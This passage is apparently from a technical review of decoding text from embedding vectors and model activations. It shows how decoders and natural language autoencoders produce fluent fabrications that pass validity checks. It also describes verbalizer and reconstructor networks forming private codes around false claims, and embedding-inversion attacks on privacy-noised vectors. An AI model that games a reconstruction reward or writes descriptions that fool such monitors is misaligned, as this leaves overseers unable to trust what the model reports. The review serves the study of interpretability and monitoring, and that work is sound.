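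A second test used stronger noise and a different score, the word similarity between the decoded text and what the same model writes from the clean representation. The spread in the table is the standard deviation of the representation's entries, which matters because the same σ disturbs a representation more when its entries are small.

| Version | Spread of entries | σ = 1.0 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2.0 |
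|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, first training stage | 2.21 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.973 |
| Qwen, final | 0.97 | 0.999 | 0.853 | 0.263 |
| Gemma, final | 5.08 | 0.995 | 0.943 | 0.573 |

The final Qwen version's entries are less than half the size of the earlier version's, so the same σ adds more noise relative to the representation, which can make this version look fragile. At σ = 1.0, the noise is about as long as the representation, and the text barely changes. Most of the text disappears only when the noise is twice as long as the representation. For vec2text, noise about a quarter as long as the vector was enough to have this effect, again assuming the vector has length 1.

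Two differences probably explain this. The Qwen representation has 229,376 numbers for at most 1,024 tokens, or at least 224 per token, while a GTR vector has 24 per token for a 32-token text. The extra numbers leave room for redundancy. Pathak and colleagues also added noise with σ = 0.1 during training, so mildly noisy representations are within this decoder's training distribution.

The results of the two tests are hard to reconcile. If the errors are scattered, a BLEU of 92.7 at σ = 0.5 would mean that roughly 3% of the words are wrong, but the Gemma version's word similarity is 0.995 at twice that noise. The tests must differ in more than the score they use. In both tests, moderate noise does little damage.

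### Noise on SONAR and two other encoders

Landau, Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026), in *The Semantic Bottleneck*, compared three encoders for a brain-decoding project. They needed vectors that a decoder could still turn into text after an imperfect prediction, so they added increasing amounts of noise to SONAR, T5 and ada-002 vectors and decoded the results. They scored the text with BERTScore, which compares words using a language model's vectors and so gives partial credit for similar meanings.

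| Encoder | BERTScore of clean decoding | Regularity of decline under noise (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| SONAR | 0.981 | 0.902 |
| T5 | 0.813 | 0.333 |
| ada-002 | 0.888 | 0.925 |

The last column, which Landau and colleagues call "soft reversibility", measures how closely the scores follow a fitted curve as noise increases. SONAR's R² of 0.902 means that the noise level accounts for about 90% of the variation in its scores, not that SONAR keeps 90% of its quality. A decoder whose quality fell steadily to zero could still have a high R².

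This was an informal test for choosing an encoder, and its main result is a set of curves. They suggest that the overall meaning of text decoded from SONAR and ada-002 degrades smoothly, while T5's decline is much harder to predict. Facts could still change abruptly while BERTScore declines smoothly, because replacing one surname with another hardly alters the score.

### Decoding the midpoint of two texts

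Blending moves a text's vector towards that of another real text instead of in a random direction. Pathak and colleagues encoded pairs of texts, averaged each pair's representations number by number, and decoded the result. They present six examples and no scores, so the test is informal, but it is one of the few with decoded text available to read.

| Text A | Text B | Decoded midpoint |
|---|---|---|
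| A tabby cat lies by a window near a cup of tea and a novel. | A golden retriever lies by a window near a cup of coffee and a newspaper. | A "golden cat" lies by a window near a cup of coffee and a novel. |
| Biology students observe yeast and argue that temperature affects the culture. | Astronomy students observe galaxies and argue that dust affects the measurement. | Astronomy students observe galaxies and argue that temperature affects the measurement. |
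| A city should expand bike lanes because safer streets reduce injuries. | A city should remove bike lanes because narrower roads slow emergency vehicles. | A city should expand bike lanes because "safer roads slow emergency injuries". |
| A legal memorandum explains why a contract is unenforceable. | A child in a fairy tale follows a blue firefly through a forest. | The contract "cannot be enforced because firefly through forged enchanted forest". |

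For the first pair, the decoder writes a specific sentence with parts from both texts, rather than a semantic average, which might be a sentence about a pet by a window. Pathak and colleagues describe the typical result as a recombination of phrases that keeps the sentence structure of one or both texts. Readable grammar therefore doesn't show that the decoder has found a sensible meaning between the two.

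The examples also suggest that a blend decodes to garbage when the source texts differ in structure and to plausible invention when their structures are similar. The midpoint of the memorandum and the fairy tale decodes to visibly broken text. The two student texts have almost the same structure, so the decoder can take either text's phrase at each point and still produce a normal sentence. Only three of the 26 words in its output differ from the astronomy text, but one of them, "temperature", changes what the students argue to a claim that neither source supports. Measured by word overlap, this would still count as a very good decoding of the astronomy text.

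The vector seems to supply the parts here, since coffee, the novel and the galaxies all come from the two sources. The false claims arise from how the decoder combines these parts. A decoder can therefore fabricate without adding outside knowledge, so the view that its language model fills the gaps only partly explains fabrication.

### Why a predictor may produce blends

A model can also produce a blended vector by accident, when it predicts a vector and more than one answer is possible. *Let's Predict Sentence by Sentence* (Hwang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) discusses this problem for models that predict the next sentence's vector. It follows earlier work on Large Concept Models, which write text by predicting one sentence vector after another.

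Suppose two continuations are equally likely and have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). A predictor that always predicts the first vector has a squared error of 0 half the time and 2 the other half, for an average of 1. A predictor that returns the midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), has a squared error of 0.5 every time. Training on squared error therefore favors the midpoint, although neither continuation has that vector.

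The best prediction moves farther from every real candidate as the number of equally likely continuations grows. The average of k unrelated vectors of length 1 has a length of 1/√k and lies √(1 − 1/k) from each of them. With four equally likely continuations, the best prediction under squared error is half the normal length and lies 0.87 from every real candidate, three times the displacement that ruined vec2text's output.

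Squared error works much better when there is only one right answer, so a predicted vector isn't necessarily a bad one. Pathak and colleagues trained a compressor to reduce the 256 vectors of their Qwen autoencoder to 64 and expand them again. They trained it only to minimize the squared error between the original and expanded vectors, after rescaling. The unchanged decoder scored 97.8 BLEU on the expanded vectors, compared with 99.9 on the originals. Exact matches fell from 92.8% to 34.2%, but word-level errors averaged only 1.2% of a text's length. The compressor starts from the complete representation of the text, so it doesn't have to average over different possible texts.

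### Predicting the next sentence

Hwang and colleagues train their predictor through the decoder instead of using squared error. The predictor takes a question and the vectors of the reasoning steps so far, and outputs a vector for the next step. A frozen decoder turns this vector into token probabilities, and the loss is the cross-entropy on the true next sentence. This pushes the predictor towards vectors that the decoder can decode. A second loss term pulls each predicted vector closer to the true sentence's vector than to the vectors of other sentences.

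In one version, each vector comes from an autoencoder that learned to reproduce single reasoning steps. The table compares clean decoding with the percentage of correct final answers on four reasoning tests. In the second-to-last row, the system decodes each predicted vector into a sentence and re-encodes it before taking the next step. In the last row, it feeds the predicted vector straight back in.

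| | Logic (ProsQA) | Common sense (CSQA) | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Planning (Blocksworld) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean vectors decoded exactly | 100.0 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
| Correct answers, no reasoning steps | 76.7 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 36.8 |
| Correct answers, steps written as text | 77.5 | 35.7 | 43.4 | 84.3 |
| Correct answers, vectors decoded and re-encoded | 83.6 | 28.5 | 38.9 | 32.9 |
| Correct answers, vectors fed back directly | 86.0 | 27.5 | 29.6 | 30.8 |

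The planning column shows most clearly that a perfect score on clean vectors doesn't guarantee correct decoded steps. The decoder reproduces every clean sentence perfectly, but the system with predicted vectors solves fewer problems than a model that skips the reasoning. The answers don't show whether the predicted vectors stood for the wrong sentences or lay between several sentences. Vectors trained to predict the next step rather than reproduce a given one did much better on planning, with 67% to 81% of answers correct in most versions.

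Hwang and colleagues also added random noise to the vectors with 50% probability, following the Large Concept Model team. Accuracy fell faster on mathematics than on common-sense questions. Decoding and re-encoding each step made the system more robust than staying in vector space, though they report this only as curves. They attribute the robustness to the decoding step, which filters out small disturbances by forcing the vector back to an actual sentence. But if a disturbance is large enough to change the sentence, the system continues from a clean vector of the wrong sentence, with no noise left to reveal the mistake.

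Fluent output can also be a poor account of what the system is doing. Hwang and colleagues passed vectors from inside the predictor to the sentence decoder, including vectors from middle layers that the decoder had not trained on. In one example, the question is why a hungry person would go fishing. The decoded steps include general statements about hunger and a statement that people fish "for fun". The system correctly chooses "catching fish" over "have fun", which was also a possible answer. A vector from a middle layer decodes to a sentence about fishing as a direct source of food, which fits the chosen answer better. All of these sentences read normally, so a reader can't tell from their fluency which of them, if any, affected the choice.

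Hwang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate decoded reasoning on a scale of 1 to 5. Most scores were above 3, but they were lower than those for reasoning written as ordinary text, and soundness scored lowest. Soundness is closer to factual support than word overlap is, but the rating measures how logically the sentences follow from each other and doesn't count claims without a source.

### Captions from generated vectors

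Image captioning allows a more direct check, because a judge can compare the decoded text with a picture. Pathak and colleagues trained a diffusion model, which refines random noise in steps, to generate an LLMAE representation from an image. The frozen decoder then wrote a caption from that representation. GPT-4o judged the captions for 600 test images.

The judge scores captions from 0 to 6. Under its instructions, a score of 1 or 2 means the caption contains at least one hallucination, and a score of 3 or more requires a caption with none. The Gemma version averaged 3.44, well below the 5.90 of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. It scored at least 2 on 87.5% of the images and never scored 0, so the other 12.5% scored 1. At least one caption in eight therefore had an invented detail, and the share is higher if any caption scored exactly 2.

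One image shows a sign for "MAVERICK TENNIS" with a horse's head on a blue metal wall. The caption correctly describes the blue wall and says that the horse is orange, but it adds a tail that isn't there. It calls the subject "Convention Tennis Tennis" and quotes the words "Correspondence TNINS". The second phrase is visibly garbled, but the first puts an ordinary English word in the wrong place and could pass for a real name if "Tennis" weren't repeated. A language model's summary of the judge's comments lists similar problems elsewhere, including false brand names, wrong counts and extra turrets on tanks.

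These errors could come from the generated representation or from the decoder's own language model. To measure how much the decoder contributes, Pathak and colleagues generated five representations for each of 24 images. For each image, they decoded one representation five times with random sampling, then decoded all five once each with the same random seed. The word edit distance between two captions ranges from 0 for identical texts to 1 for entirely different ones.

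| What varied | What stayed the same | Average edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices in decoding | Representation | 0.016 |
| Representation | Random seed for decoding | 0.829 |

In the paper's squirrel example, two decodings of the same representation differ only in "toward" and "towards". The generated representation thus determines nearly every word, presumably including any false ones. The decoder's prior may still matter, since a decoder can decode a vector incorrectly in the same way every time, but the errors don't vary randomly from one sample to the next.

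Disagreement between repeated decodings is therefore a less reliable warning sign here than it was for random vectors, whose decodings varied widely in meaning. When repeated decodings agree, the representation strongly favors one text, but it may still be wrong. Generating several representations for the same image and comparing their decodings is a better test, although some disagreement will come from captions that mention different true details.

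### From brain recordings to sentences

Brain recordings give a predictor much less information than images do. Landau and colleagues used over 62 hours of magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields, from one person listening to Sherlock Holmes stories. They trained a network to predict each sentence's ada-002 vector from the recording, then used an existing inverter to turn the predicted vector into text. The test set had 172 sentences from separate recording sessions.

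Landau and colleagues found that matching a prediction to the right sentence isn't enough for decoding. A common training method rewards the network when its predicted vector is closer to the true vector than to the vectors of other sentences. That vector can pick the right sentence from a list but still have the wrong length or lie far from the vector of any real text. They therefore added terms to the training loss that reward closeness to the true vector and keep the predictions spread out like real vectors. Without the term for average cosine similarity, BERTScore fell from 0.830 to 0.810.

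Landau and colleagues ran the kind of noise control that exposed problems in earlier EEG systems, and it scored 0.819. The inverter scored 0.888 on clean ada-002 vectors. If these two scores are the floor and ceiling, the predicted vectors recover only about 16% of the range between them.

| Measure | MEG | Noise control |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.830 | 0.819 |
| BLEU-1, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.100 | 0.086 |
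| ROUGE-1 (overlap of single words) | 0.132 | 0.113 |

The brain signal seems to contribute something. MEG input scores higher than noise on all three measures, and the cosine between the ada-002 vectors of the decoded and true sentences is 6 points higher with MEG. Still, the decoder gets most of its BERTScore without any brain signal.

The published examples look much more like fluent invention than garbage. "That will do" becomes "Yes! That's cool". A chapter heading from *A Study in Scarlet* becomes a description of the fourth novel in a series, with Arthur Conan Doyle correctly named as the author and "William H. Hardy" added as the publisher. A sentence about a lone sentinel on a rock becomes one about a charred cliff near Melbourne. Landau and colleagues reasonably label the last pair an example of thematic similarity, but neither Melbourne nor any fire appears in the source.

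Even naming the correct author is weak evidence of decoding, because the network was trained on Sherlock Holmes stories and, according to Landau and colleagues, learned a strong bias towards them. It would be useful to compare how often the network produces Conan Doyle's name from real input and from noise. Four selected examples can't show how often the system invents a name or a place, and the overall scores don't count such inventions.

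### Clean scores, stressed scores and missing counts

None of these five studies measures how the share of unsupported claims changes as vectors move away from those of real texts. The caption judge comes closest, but it gives one score to a whole caption and doesn't relate that score to the vector's distance from real ones. A study could split the decodings at each noise level into claims, using Lek and colleagues' method, and check each claim against the source text. This would distinguish a decoder that becomes vague under noise from one that replaces the true names with false ones, even if their BLEU scores fell by the same amount.

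The scores below use different scales, so they are comparable only within a row. BLEU is out of 100.

| Stress | Decoder | Measure | Clean score | Stressed score | Unsupported claims counted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, σ = 0.01 | Vec2text, GTR vectors | BLEU | 80.4 | 10.3 | No |
| 8-bit rounding, scientific abstracts | Vec2text, GTR vectors | BLEU | 56.6 | 24.2 | No |
| Noise, σ = 0.5 | LLMAE, Gemma | BLEU | 99.5 | 92.7 | No |
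| Noise, σ = 2.0 | LLMAE, final Qwen version | Word similarity to clean decoding | 1 by definition | 0.263 | No |
| Noise, rising levels | SONAR's decoder | BERTScore | 0.981 | Curve only | No |
| Midpoint of two texts | LLMAE | Six examples, no score | None | None | No |
| Compression to 64 vectors | LLMAE, Qwen | Exact match | 92.8% | 34.2% | No |
| Predicted reasoning steps, planning | GPT-2 sentence decoder | Correct final answers | 84.3% with steps written as text | 32.9% | No |
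| Representation generated from an image | LLMAE, Gemma | Judge's score out of 6 | None | 3.44 | Partly: any hallucination lowers the score |
| Vector predicted from MEG | Inverter for ada-002 vectors | BERTScore | 0.888 | 0.830 (noise control: 0.819) | No |

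## Why fabricated text passes the usual validity checks

People who decode vectors rarely have a full record to compare the result with. An attacker who had the source text wouldn't need a decoder, and an auditor with an NLA has the text but no record of what the model was computing. Both have to rely on indirect checks.

| Check | What goes into it | What it computes |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Decoded text | How well another language model predicts the text |
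| Decoder confidence | Vector, decoded text | The probability the decoder gave to the words it wrote |
| Distance to the manifold | Vector, a reference set of real vectors | How unusual the vector is |
| Round-trip cosine | Vector, decoded text, encoder | The cosine between the vector and the re-encoded text |
| FVE | Activations, descriptions, reconstructor | The share of the variation among activations that the reconstructor recovers |
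| Retrieval | Description, a list of candidate activations | Whether the description's own activation is the best match |

None of these checks uses the source text. A passed check is therefore evidence against fabrication only if fabricated text tends to fail it.

### Fluency and decoder confidence

A fluency check flags text that another language model predicts badly. This catches visible damage, such as the decoded blend of a legal memorandum and a fairy tale. But a false surname doesn't make a sentence harder to predict and can make it easier. A language model probably assigns a higher probability to Billy Crystal than to Carl Reiner in a sentence about an award ceremony, so the fabricated sentence may get the better score.

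Vague answers also pass validity checks. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes a test of publicly released oracles for Qwen3 on safety tasks unlike their training data. The oracles often gave answers too vague to disprove, and they confidently made up specifics when pushed for them. Many apparent successes could have come from paraphrasing text near the activation.

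Decoder confidence is based on the probabilities the decoder gave its own tokens. Suppose it writes 30 tokens, giving 29 of them a probability of 0.95 each and the host's surname only 0.3. The geometric mean is 0.91 per token, compared with 0.95 if the surname had also been given 0.95, so a score for the whole sentence nearly hides the guess. Checking each token's probability separately would reveal it.

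Even then, the check catches only details the decoder is uncertain about. The image captions that Pathak and colleagues decoded hardly changed between samples, yet at least one in eight contained an invented detail. If a wrong vector strongly favors a false detail, the decoder will write it with high confidence.

### Distance from real vectors

Manifold checks compare the vector with a reference set of vectors from real texts. The simplest measures the distance to the nearest few of them. Mahalanobis distance also takes into account how widely real vectors spread in each direction:

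D(e) = √((e − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − μ))

Here μ is the average of the reference vectors and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much the entries vary and how they vary together. Suppose the vectors have two independent entries with standard deviations of 2 and 0.1. A vector that differs from the average by 1 in the first entry alone has D = 0.5, which is ordinary, but one that differs by 1 in the second alone has D = 10, which real vectors would almost never have.

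A check that flags only large Mahalanobis distances can miss blends of real vectors. For real vectors, the squared distance D² averages d, the number of entries. The average of two unrelated real vectors is closer to the mean μ, and its expected D² is d/2. With 768 entries, the typical distances are about 27.7 for a real vector and 19.6 for the blend, so the check would rate the blend as more normal than most real vectors. Flagging unusually small distances as well would fix this.

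Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimates how many directions the real vectors fill in the neighborhood of e. If they fill m dimensions evenly, doubling the radius around e takes in 2ᵐ times as many of them. The usual estimate comes from the distances r₁ to rₖ of the k nearest neighbors:

LID(e) = −1 / [(1/k) Σ log(rᵢ / rₖ)]

When the neighbors are all at nearly the same distance, the logarithms are close to 0 and the LID estimate is high. Random noise adds a similar amount to the squared distance of every neighbor, which makes the distances more alike and raises the estimate.

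None of these checks can distinguish a supported text from an unsupported one decoded from the same vector, because they score only the vector. Suppose a check accepts a decoding when s(e), a score computed only from the vector e, is below a threshold t. If a decoder produces two texts from e, one naming Reiner and the other Crystal, both receive the same score, so the check must accept both or reject both. Better measurement can't remove this limit, because it holds for any choice of s and t.

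A manifold check can still help across different vectors, but only to the extent that fabrication becomes more common with distance from the manifold. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 vectors are normal and 200 are abnormal, and that the decoder fabricates something for 320 of the normal ones and 180 of the abnormal ones, or 50% overall. A perfect manifold check discards all 200 abnormal vectors and leaves a fabrication rate of 40%. No manifold check can do better in this example, because the remaining fabrications come from normal vectors. For the released NLAs, where at least three quarters of the assessed claims fail on unaltered activations, such a check would leave most of the problem in place.

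### Denoised vectors with a normal dimensionality

A privacy experiment shows that decoded text can score normally and still be far from correct. In *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tried to decode vectors whose owner had added noise at σ = 0.01, the level that best protected text from vec2text without harming search. They assumed an attacker who can send texts to the noisy encoder but never receives a clean vector.

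Their method begins with a network h that moves each noisy vector y back towards its clean version z. Ordinary training would minimise the squared distance between h(y) and z, but the attacker doesn't have z. A result called Stein's unbiased risk estimate gets around this if the noise is normal and its strength is known:

E‖h(y) − z‖² = E[‖h(y) − y‖² + 2σ² div h(y)] − dσ²

The divergence, div h(y), adds up how much each output number changes when the matching input number changes. A network that returns its input unchanged has a divergence of d, so the right-hand side becomes 0 + 2dσ² − dσ² = dσ², which is the expected squared length of the noise. The attacker has access to everything on the right-hand side and can train the network to reduce it.

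Wang and colleagues then trained a vec2text decoder on the denoised vectors, and later trained both networks together. They estimated LID from 100 nearest neighbors in a reference set of clean vectors. Adding noise raised the average LID of clean vectors from 47.65 to 51.15. The average fell to 47.19 after the first stage of denoising and was 47.65 again after joint training.

The text improved a great deal but did not become correct. The table gives results for GTR vectors, with both scores out of 100.

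| Vectors | Decoder's training vectors | BLEU | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 62.5 | 86.6 |
| Noisy | Clean | 13.5 | 50.1 |
| Noisy | Noisy | 19.2 | 58.1 |
| Denoised, after joint training | Denoised | 48.8 | 77.2 |

The rise from 13.5 to 48.8 supports the recovery view. It shows that much of the text was still recoverable from the noisy vectors, which Morris and colleagues left untested. Simply training on noisy vectors helped much less. But if the two texts are equally long, a token F1 of 77.2 still leaves nearly a quarter of the decoded tokens unmatched. Wang and colleagues don't count how many of those tokens belong to false claims.

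The denoised vectors were normal, but they weren't in the right place. On GTR, the first stage raised the average cosine with the true clean vector from 0.918 to 0.932, reducing the angle from about 23 degrees to 21. (With the same noise, vectors of length 1 would have started at a cosine of 0.96, so GTR's vectors must be shorter.) Joint training returned the average LID to exactly the clean value but left the vectors slightly farther from the correct ones than the first stage had. The text still improved because the decoder had adapted to these vectors.

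Even clean vectors, which lie on the manifold by definition, decoded to text with a BLEU of only 62.5. It is also unclear how well LID would work as a check on a single vector, because Wang and colleagues report means and medians, and the LID values of individual clean and noisy vectors may overlap considerably.

### A real vector for the wrong sentence

An incorrectly predicted vector can pass every check at once. Suppose a system decodes brain recordings of a person listening to the sentence in which Carl Reiner hosts the ceremony. The predictor mistakenly outputs the exact vector that the encoder gives for the Billy Crystal version, and the decoder turns it into the Crystal sentence, word for word.

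The text gets the host wrong but still passes the usual validity checks. It is fluent, and the decoder assigns it high probability because it trained on similar pairs of vectors and text. The vector is at distance zero from a real vector, re-encoding the text gives a cosine of 1, and repeated sampling produces the same sentence every time.

Improving these checks would not help. If a second person really did listen to the Crystal sentence, and the predictor got this one right, the vector and the decoded text would be the same for both people. Any score that depends only on the vector and the text would then also be the same, even though the text is supported in one case and fabricated in the other. A retrieval test would expose the error if the list included the Reiner vector and the experimenter had marked it as the right answer, but in actual use nobody knows which vector to mark.

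The studies of predicted vectors don't report how often this happens. Methods that keep predictions close to real vectors may make it more common, because they can move a prediction that lies between the vectors of two sentences to the wrong one. The loss terms that Landau and colleagues used to keep predicted vectors realistic carry this risk. The mistakes that remain after such training should be harder to detect from the vector.

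### Re-encoding the text

The round-trip check does use the decoded text, so it can separate two texts that come from the same vector. It accepts any text in the set

S(e, τ) = {x : cos(φ(x), e) ≥ τ}

where φ is the encoder and τ is the threshold. A fabrication passes if it falls inside this set.

A constructed example shows how text with a swapped name can pass a similarity check. Suppose that an encoder uses separate parts of its vector for the event (60% of the squared length), the date (20%), the wording (15%) and the host (5%). If two texts have these same shares, their cosine similarity is the average of the similarities of their parts, weighted by share. Assume that the host parts for Reiner and Crystal have a similarity of 0.6, since both are American comedians. Assume also that rewording the sentence lowers the wording similarity to 0.7, and that changing the date lowers the date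 similarity to 0.8.

| Decoded text | Calculation | Cosine with the source's vector |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong host, same wording | 0.60 + 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.6 | 0.980 |
| Accurate, reworded | 0.60 + 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.7 + 0.05 | 0.955 |
| Wrong host and date, same wording | 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.8 + 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.6 | 0.940 |

With τ = 0.95, the check accepts the text that names the wrong host and rejects the text with two errors. Raising τ to 0.97 excludes the accurate text but still accepts the one with the wrong host, so no threshold accepts the former while rejecting the latter. Any other name at least as similar to Reiner's would pass too, so the set of accepted texts may contain hundreds of contradictory sentences about who hosted.

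Real encoders don't divide their vectors so neatly, but real drafts show the same pattern. According to The Gradient, the embeddings of the first drafts from vec2text's inverter had a cosine similarity of around 0.97 with the target vector. Almost none of the drafts matched the source exactly, and their BLEU score was about 30. The inverter usually got the topic right, but it lost the word order and often got most of the words wrong. The second draft about Nabo Gass reached 0.99 even though its date and town were false.

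A cosine of exactly 1 is much stronger evidence. The Gradient reports that no wrong draft in the vec2text experiments had the same vector as its source. If the vector is clean and the encoder is known, a cosine of 1 therefore almost certainly means that the decoder has found the source text. Just below 1, a person has to choose a threshold and can't tell from the cosine whether the draft has a missing comma or a wrong birthplace.

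Even this certainty is lost when the encoder adds fresh noise to every vector it returns, as in the setting that Wang and colleagues study. Both vectors in the comparison are then noisy, and the expected length of the combined noise is √2 · σ√d, or 0.39 for GTR, compared with 0.28 for one noisy vector. Adding noise once lowers a vector's cosine with its clean version to 0.918. Two separately noised copies of the same vector therefore have a cosine of about 0.918², or 0.84, so even the exact source text would score only that much.

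### When the decoder searches for a high score

Many decoders use the round-trip score while generating text, which makes the score a weaker test of that text. The score is a strong test when the decoder doesn't use it. Suppose such a decoder finds the right text 30% of the time, the right text always passes a certain threshold, and one wrong text in a thousand passes by chance. Then 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.001) = 99.8% of the decodings that pass are right.

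Now suppose that whenever this decoder fails to find the right text, it tries 5,000 wrong ones and returns any that passes. If the texts pass independently, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3%. Nearly every failure now passes the same threshold, so only about 30% of the passing texts are right, and passing is almost no evidence that a text is right.

ZSInvert comes close to this extreme. It considers 900 candidates for each token it adds and keeps those closest to the target. Wang and colleagues ran it on noisy vectors from GTE-base, another search encoder. They report the cosine similarity between the vectors of the decoded text and the source.

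| Decoder | Input | Cosine | BLEU | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2text | Clean vectors | 0.921 | 43.9 | 76.2 |
| ZSInvert | Noisy vectors | 0.964 | 1.0 | 11.9 |
| Vec2text trained on noisy vectors | Noisy vectors | 0.752 | 12.5 | 39.6 |
| Denoising method, after joint training | Noisy vectors | 0.856 | 31.5 | 63.4 |

ZSInvert ranks first by cosine, ahead even of vec2text on clean vectors, but last by a wide margin on both measures of the text. Its developers reported a token F1 of 50 to 60 for clean vectors, far above its score here, so the comparison may be unfair to the method. Wang and colleagues say that its output is often hard to read, so a fluency check would catch some of these failures. Still, the table shows that a method can reach a cosine of 0.96 while getting nearly all the words wrong.

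NLAs face a similar problem, because reconstruction is both the verbalizer's reward and the usual measure of its success. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) studied this with small artificial stories and marketplace scenes, built from templates so that the correct value of every slot is known. In all five runs of standard training, the verbalizer and the reconstructor developed private codes, in which the verbalizer wrote something false and the reconstruction depended on it.

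In one run, such a code occupied a slot that the target model had not yet read when Dingeto recorded the activation, so the words can't have described anything in the activation. They instead carried other information from the verbalizer to the reconstructor. When Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never trained on this verbalizer's output, the share of coded claims on which the reconstruction depended fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims still affected the reconstruction, so the replacement wasn't simply a worse reconstructor.

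### Rebuilding an activation from its description

Anthropic says it uses reconstruction because nobody knows what an activation encodes, so a description can't be checked directly. Researchers can instead measure how close a rebuilt activation is to the original. FVE summarizes this closeness over many activations and detects descriptions that have lost most of the information. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the objective doesn't require a description to be readable or related in meaning to the activation.

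The simplest evidence that FVE doesn't measure truth comes from starting NLA training with different summaries. Lek and colleagues cite an initialization study in which NLAs with different starting points reached similar reconstruction accuracy, but their explanations varied in plausibility. Comparing those NLAs by FVE would have given no reason to prefer the ones with more plausible explanations.

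Dingeto tested individual claims by changing one specific claim in a description to a false alternative and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. The released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.84 on web text, on a scale where 0 is the similarity to a mismatched activation and 1 is perfect reconstruction. Changing a claim lowered the score by more than 0.02 for only 4.2% of the 1,517 specific claims, by more than 0.05 for 2.1%, and by more than 0.10 for 1.6%.

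The 2% figure is a lower bound. In a control, a related test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the claim test misses real dependence equally often, the true share at the middle threshold would be about 8%. This correction is rough because the two tests differ. The audit measures whether the reconstruction depends on a claim, not whether the claim is true. A true claim can leave the score unchanged when the rest of the description already supplies the same information.

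Dingeto argues that most of the missing details were never in the activations. Simple classifiers trained directly on the activations were about a third as good at recovering specific facts as at recovering the general subject. The verbalizer then has to guess the details or leave them out, and the score hardly changes either way.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* explains this insensitivity geometrically, also using an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The reconstruction is typically 22 degrees away from the true activation. Changing one token of the description moves the reconstruction by 1.6 degrees, in a direction almost perpendicular to the existing error. The two combine roughly like the sides of a right triangle, so the new error is about √(22² + 1.6²), or 22.06 degrees. The paper measured the same 0.06-degree increase for descriptions with a single falsified claim.

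Light paraphrases that kept every claim increased the error by 1.78 degrees, about thirty times as much. The score therefore penalizes rewording far more than a false claim in otherwise unchanged wording. Replacing the description with one from another conversation increased the error by 23.86 degrees, so the score does respond strongly to a change of subject.

### Picking the right activation from a list

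Retrieval tests whether a description fits its own activation better than it fits others. In *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, Chalnev (2026) developed a method much like the NLA, independently of Anthropic. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that Chalnev's descriptions picked out the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. But they were weak at classification, where simple linear classifiers on the activation did better. Chalnev calls the descriptions plausible but very lossy, and says they are usually guesses about the surrounding text.

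These results are compatible because even picking one candidate out of 1,000 takes only about 10 bits of information, which a subject, a style and a likely last word could supply. The description can then be wrong about any detail that isn't needed to rule out the other 999.

*On the Monitorability* tests this by changing the list of alternatives. It scores each candidate description by rebuilding an activation from it with the NLA's own reconstructor and measuring the cosine between that activation and the true one. In the first test, the alternatives were descriptions of other conversations, and the correct description scored higher in all 320 comparisons. In the second, the alternatives were copies of the correct description in which another language model had changed a single claim. For one conversation, it changed only the user's field, from trademark compliance to copyright compliance.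 The original scored higher in only 60.2% of these comparisons. With just 35 conversations, the 95% interval runs from 47% to 73%, which includes the 50% expected by chance.

In the retrieval test, the falsified descriptions also identified the right activation among 40 in 94.9% of cases, almost exactly the rate for the originals. Adding a false claim to a description therefore need not make it less likely to pass the test.

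One weakness of the 60.2% figure is that the experiment assumes the NLA's original description is true. If only a share p of the altered claims were true before the change, a perfect judge of truth would have to guess between two false claims in the other cases, so it would win only p + (1 − p)/2 of the comparisons. That equals 60.2% when p is about 20%, which is plausible given how many claims fail for the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA on ordinary text, although the altered claims may have been more reliable than average. The angle measurements don't depend on this assumption. They show that the reconstruction barely moves when a word changes, whether or not the original word was true.

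*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* extends the argument from details of the text to claims about the model. A description might say that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words alone may be enough to identify the activation, in which case the score does not test the claim about softening bad news. Replacing that claim with one that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as much as the new wording changed the reconstruction.

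The paper also reinterprets the deletion test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, in which true claims mattered most to the reconstruction and unrelated false claims mattered least. One would expect this order if the reconstructor responded to how close a claim is to the text's subject and true claims were the closest on average. The argument is philosophical and its examples are idealized, but the angles and the claim-changing audit support it.

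### What reconstruction does rule out

Defenders of NLAs can reply that the reconstruction check was never meant to do what these critics ask of it. It rules out one serious failure, which is text that has nothing to do with the vector. The EEG decoders that scored as well on random numbers as on real recordings would have failed a retrieval test, and so would a collapsed decoder. The NLA's 320 wins out of 320 are good evidence that it isn't ignoring its vector.

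Dingeto's controls support the reply. The reconstruction score stayed high after paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words. Fluent text therefore scores high only if its words fit the subject.

A detail that is central to the description can also strongly affect the reconstruction. For the couplet about a man and a carrot, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed every reference to a rabbit in the NLA's description to a mouse, and changed the rhymes and food to match. They reconstructed an activation from each version, then scaled the difference between the two and added it to the model's real activation. About half the time, the model then ended its line with the mouse rhyme instead of "rabbit". The reconstructor could evidently recover the planned rhyme from the description in a form the model could use.

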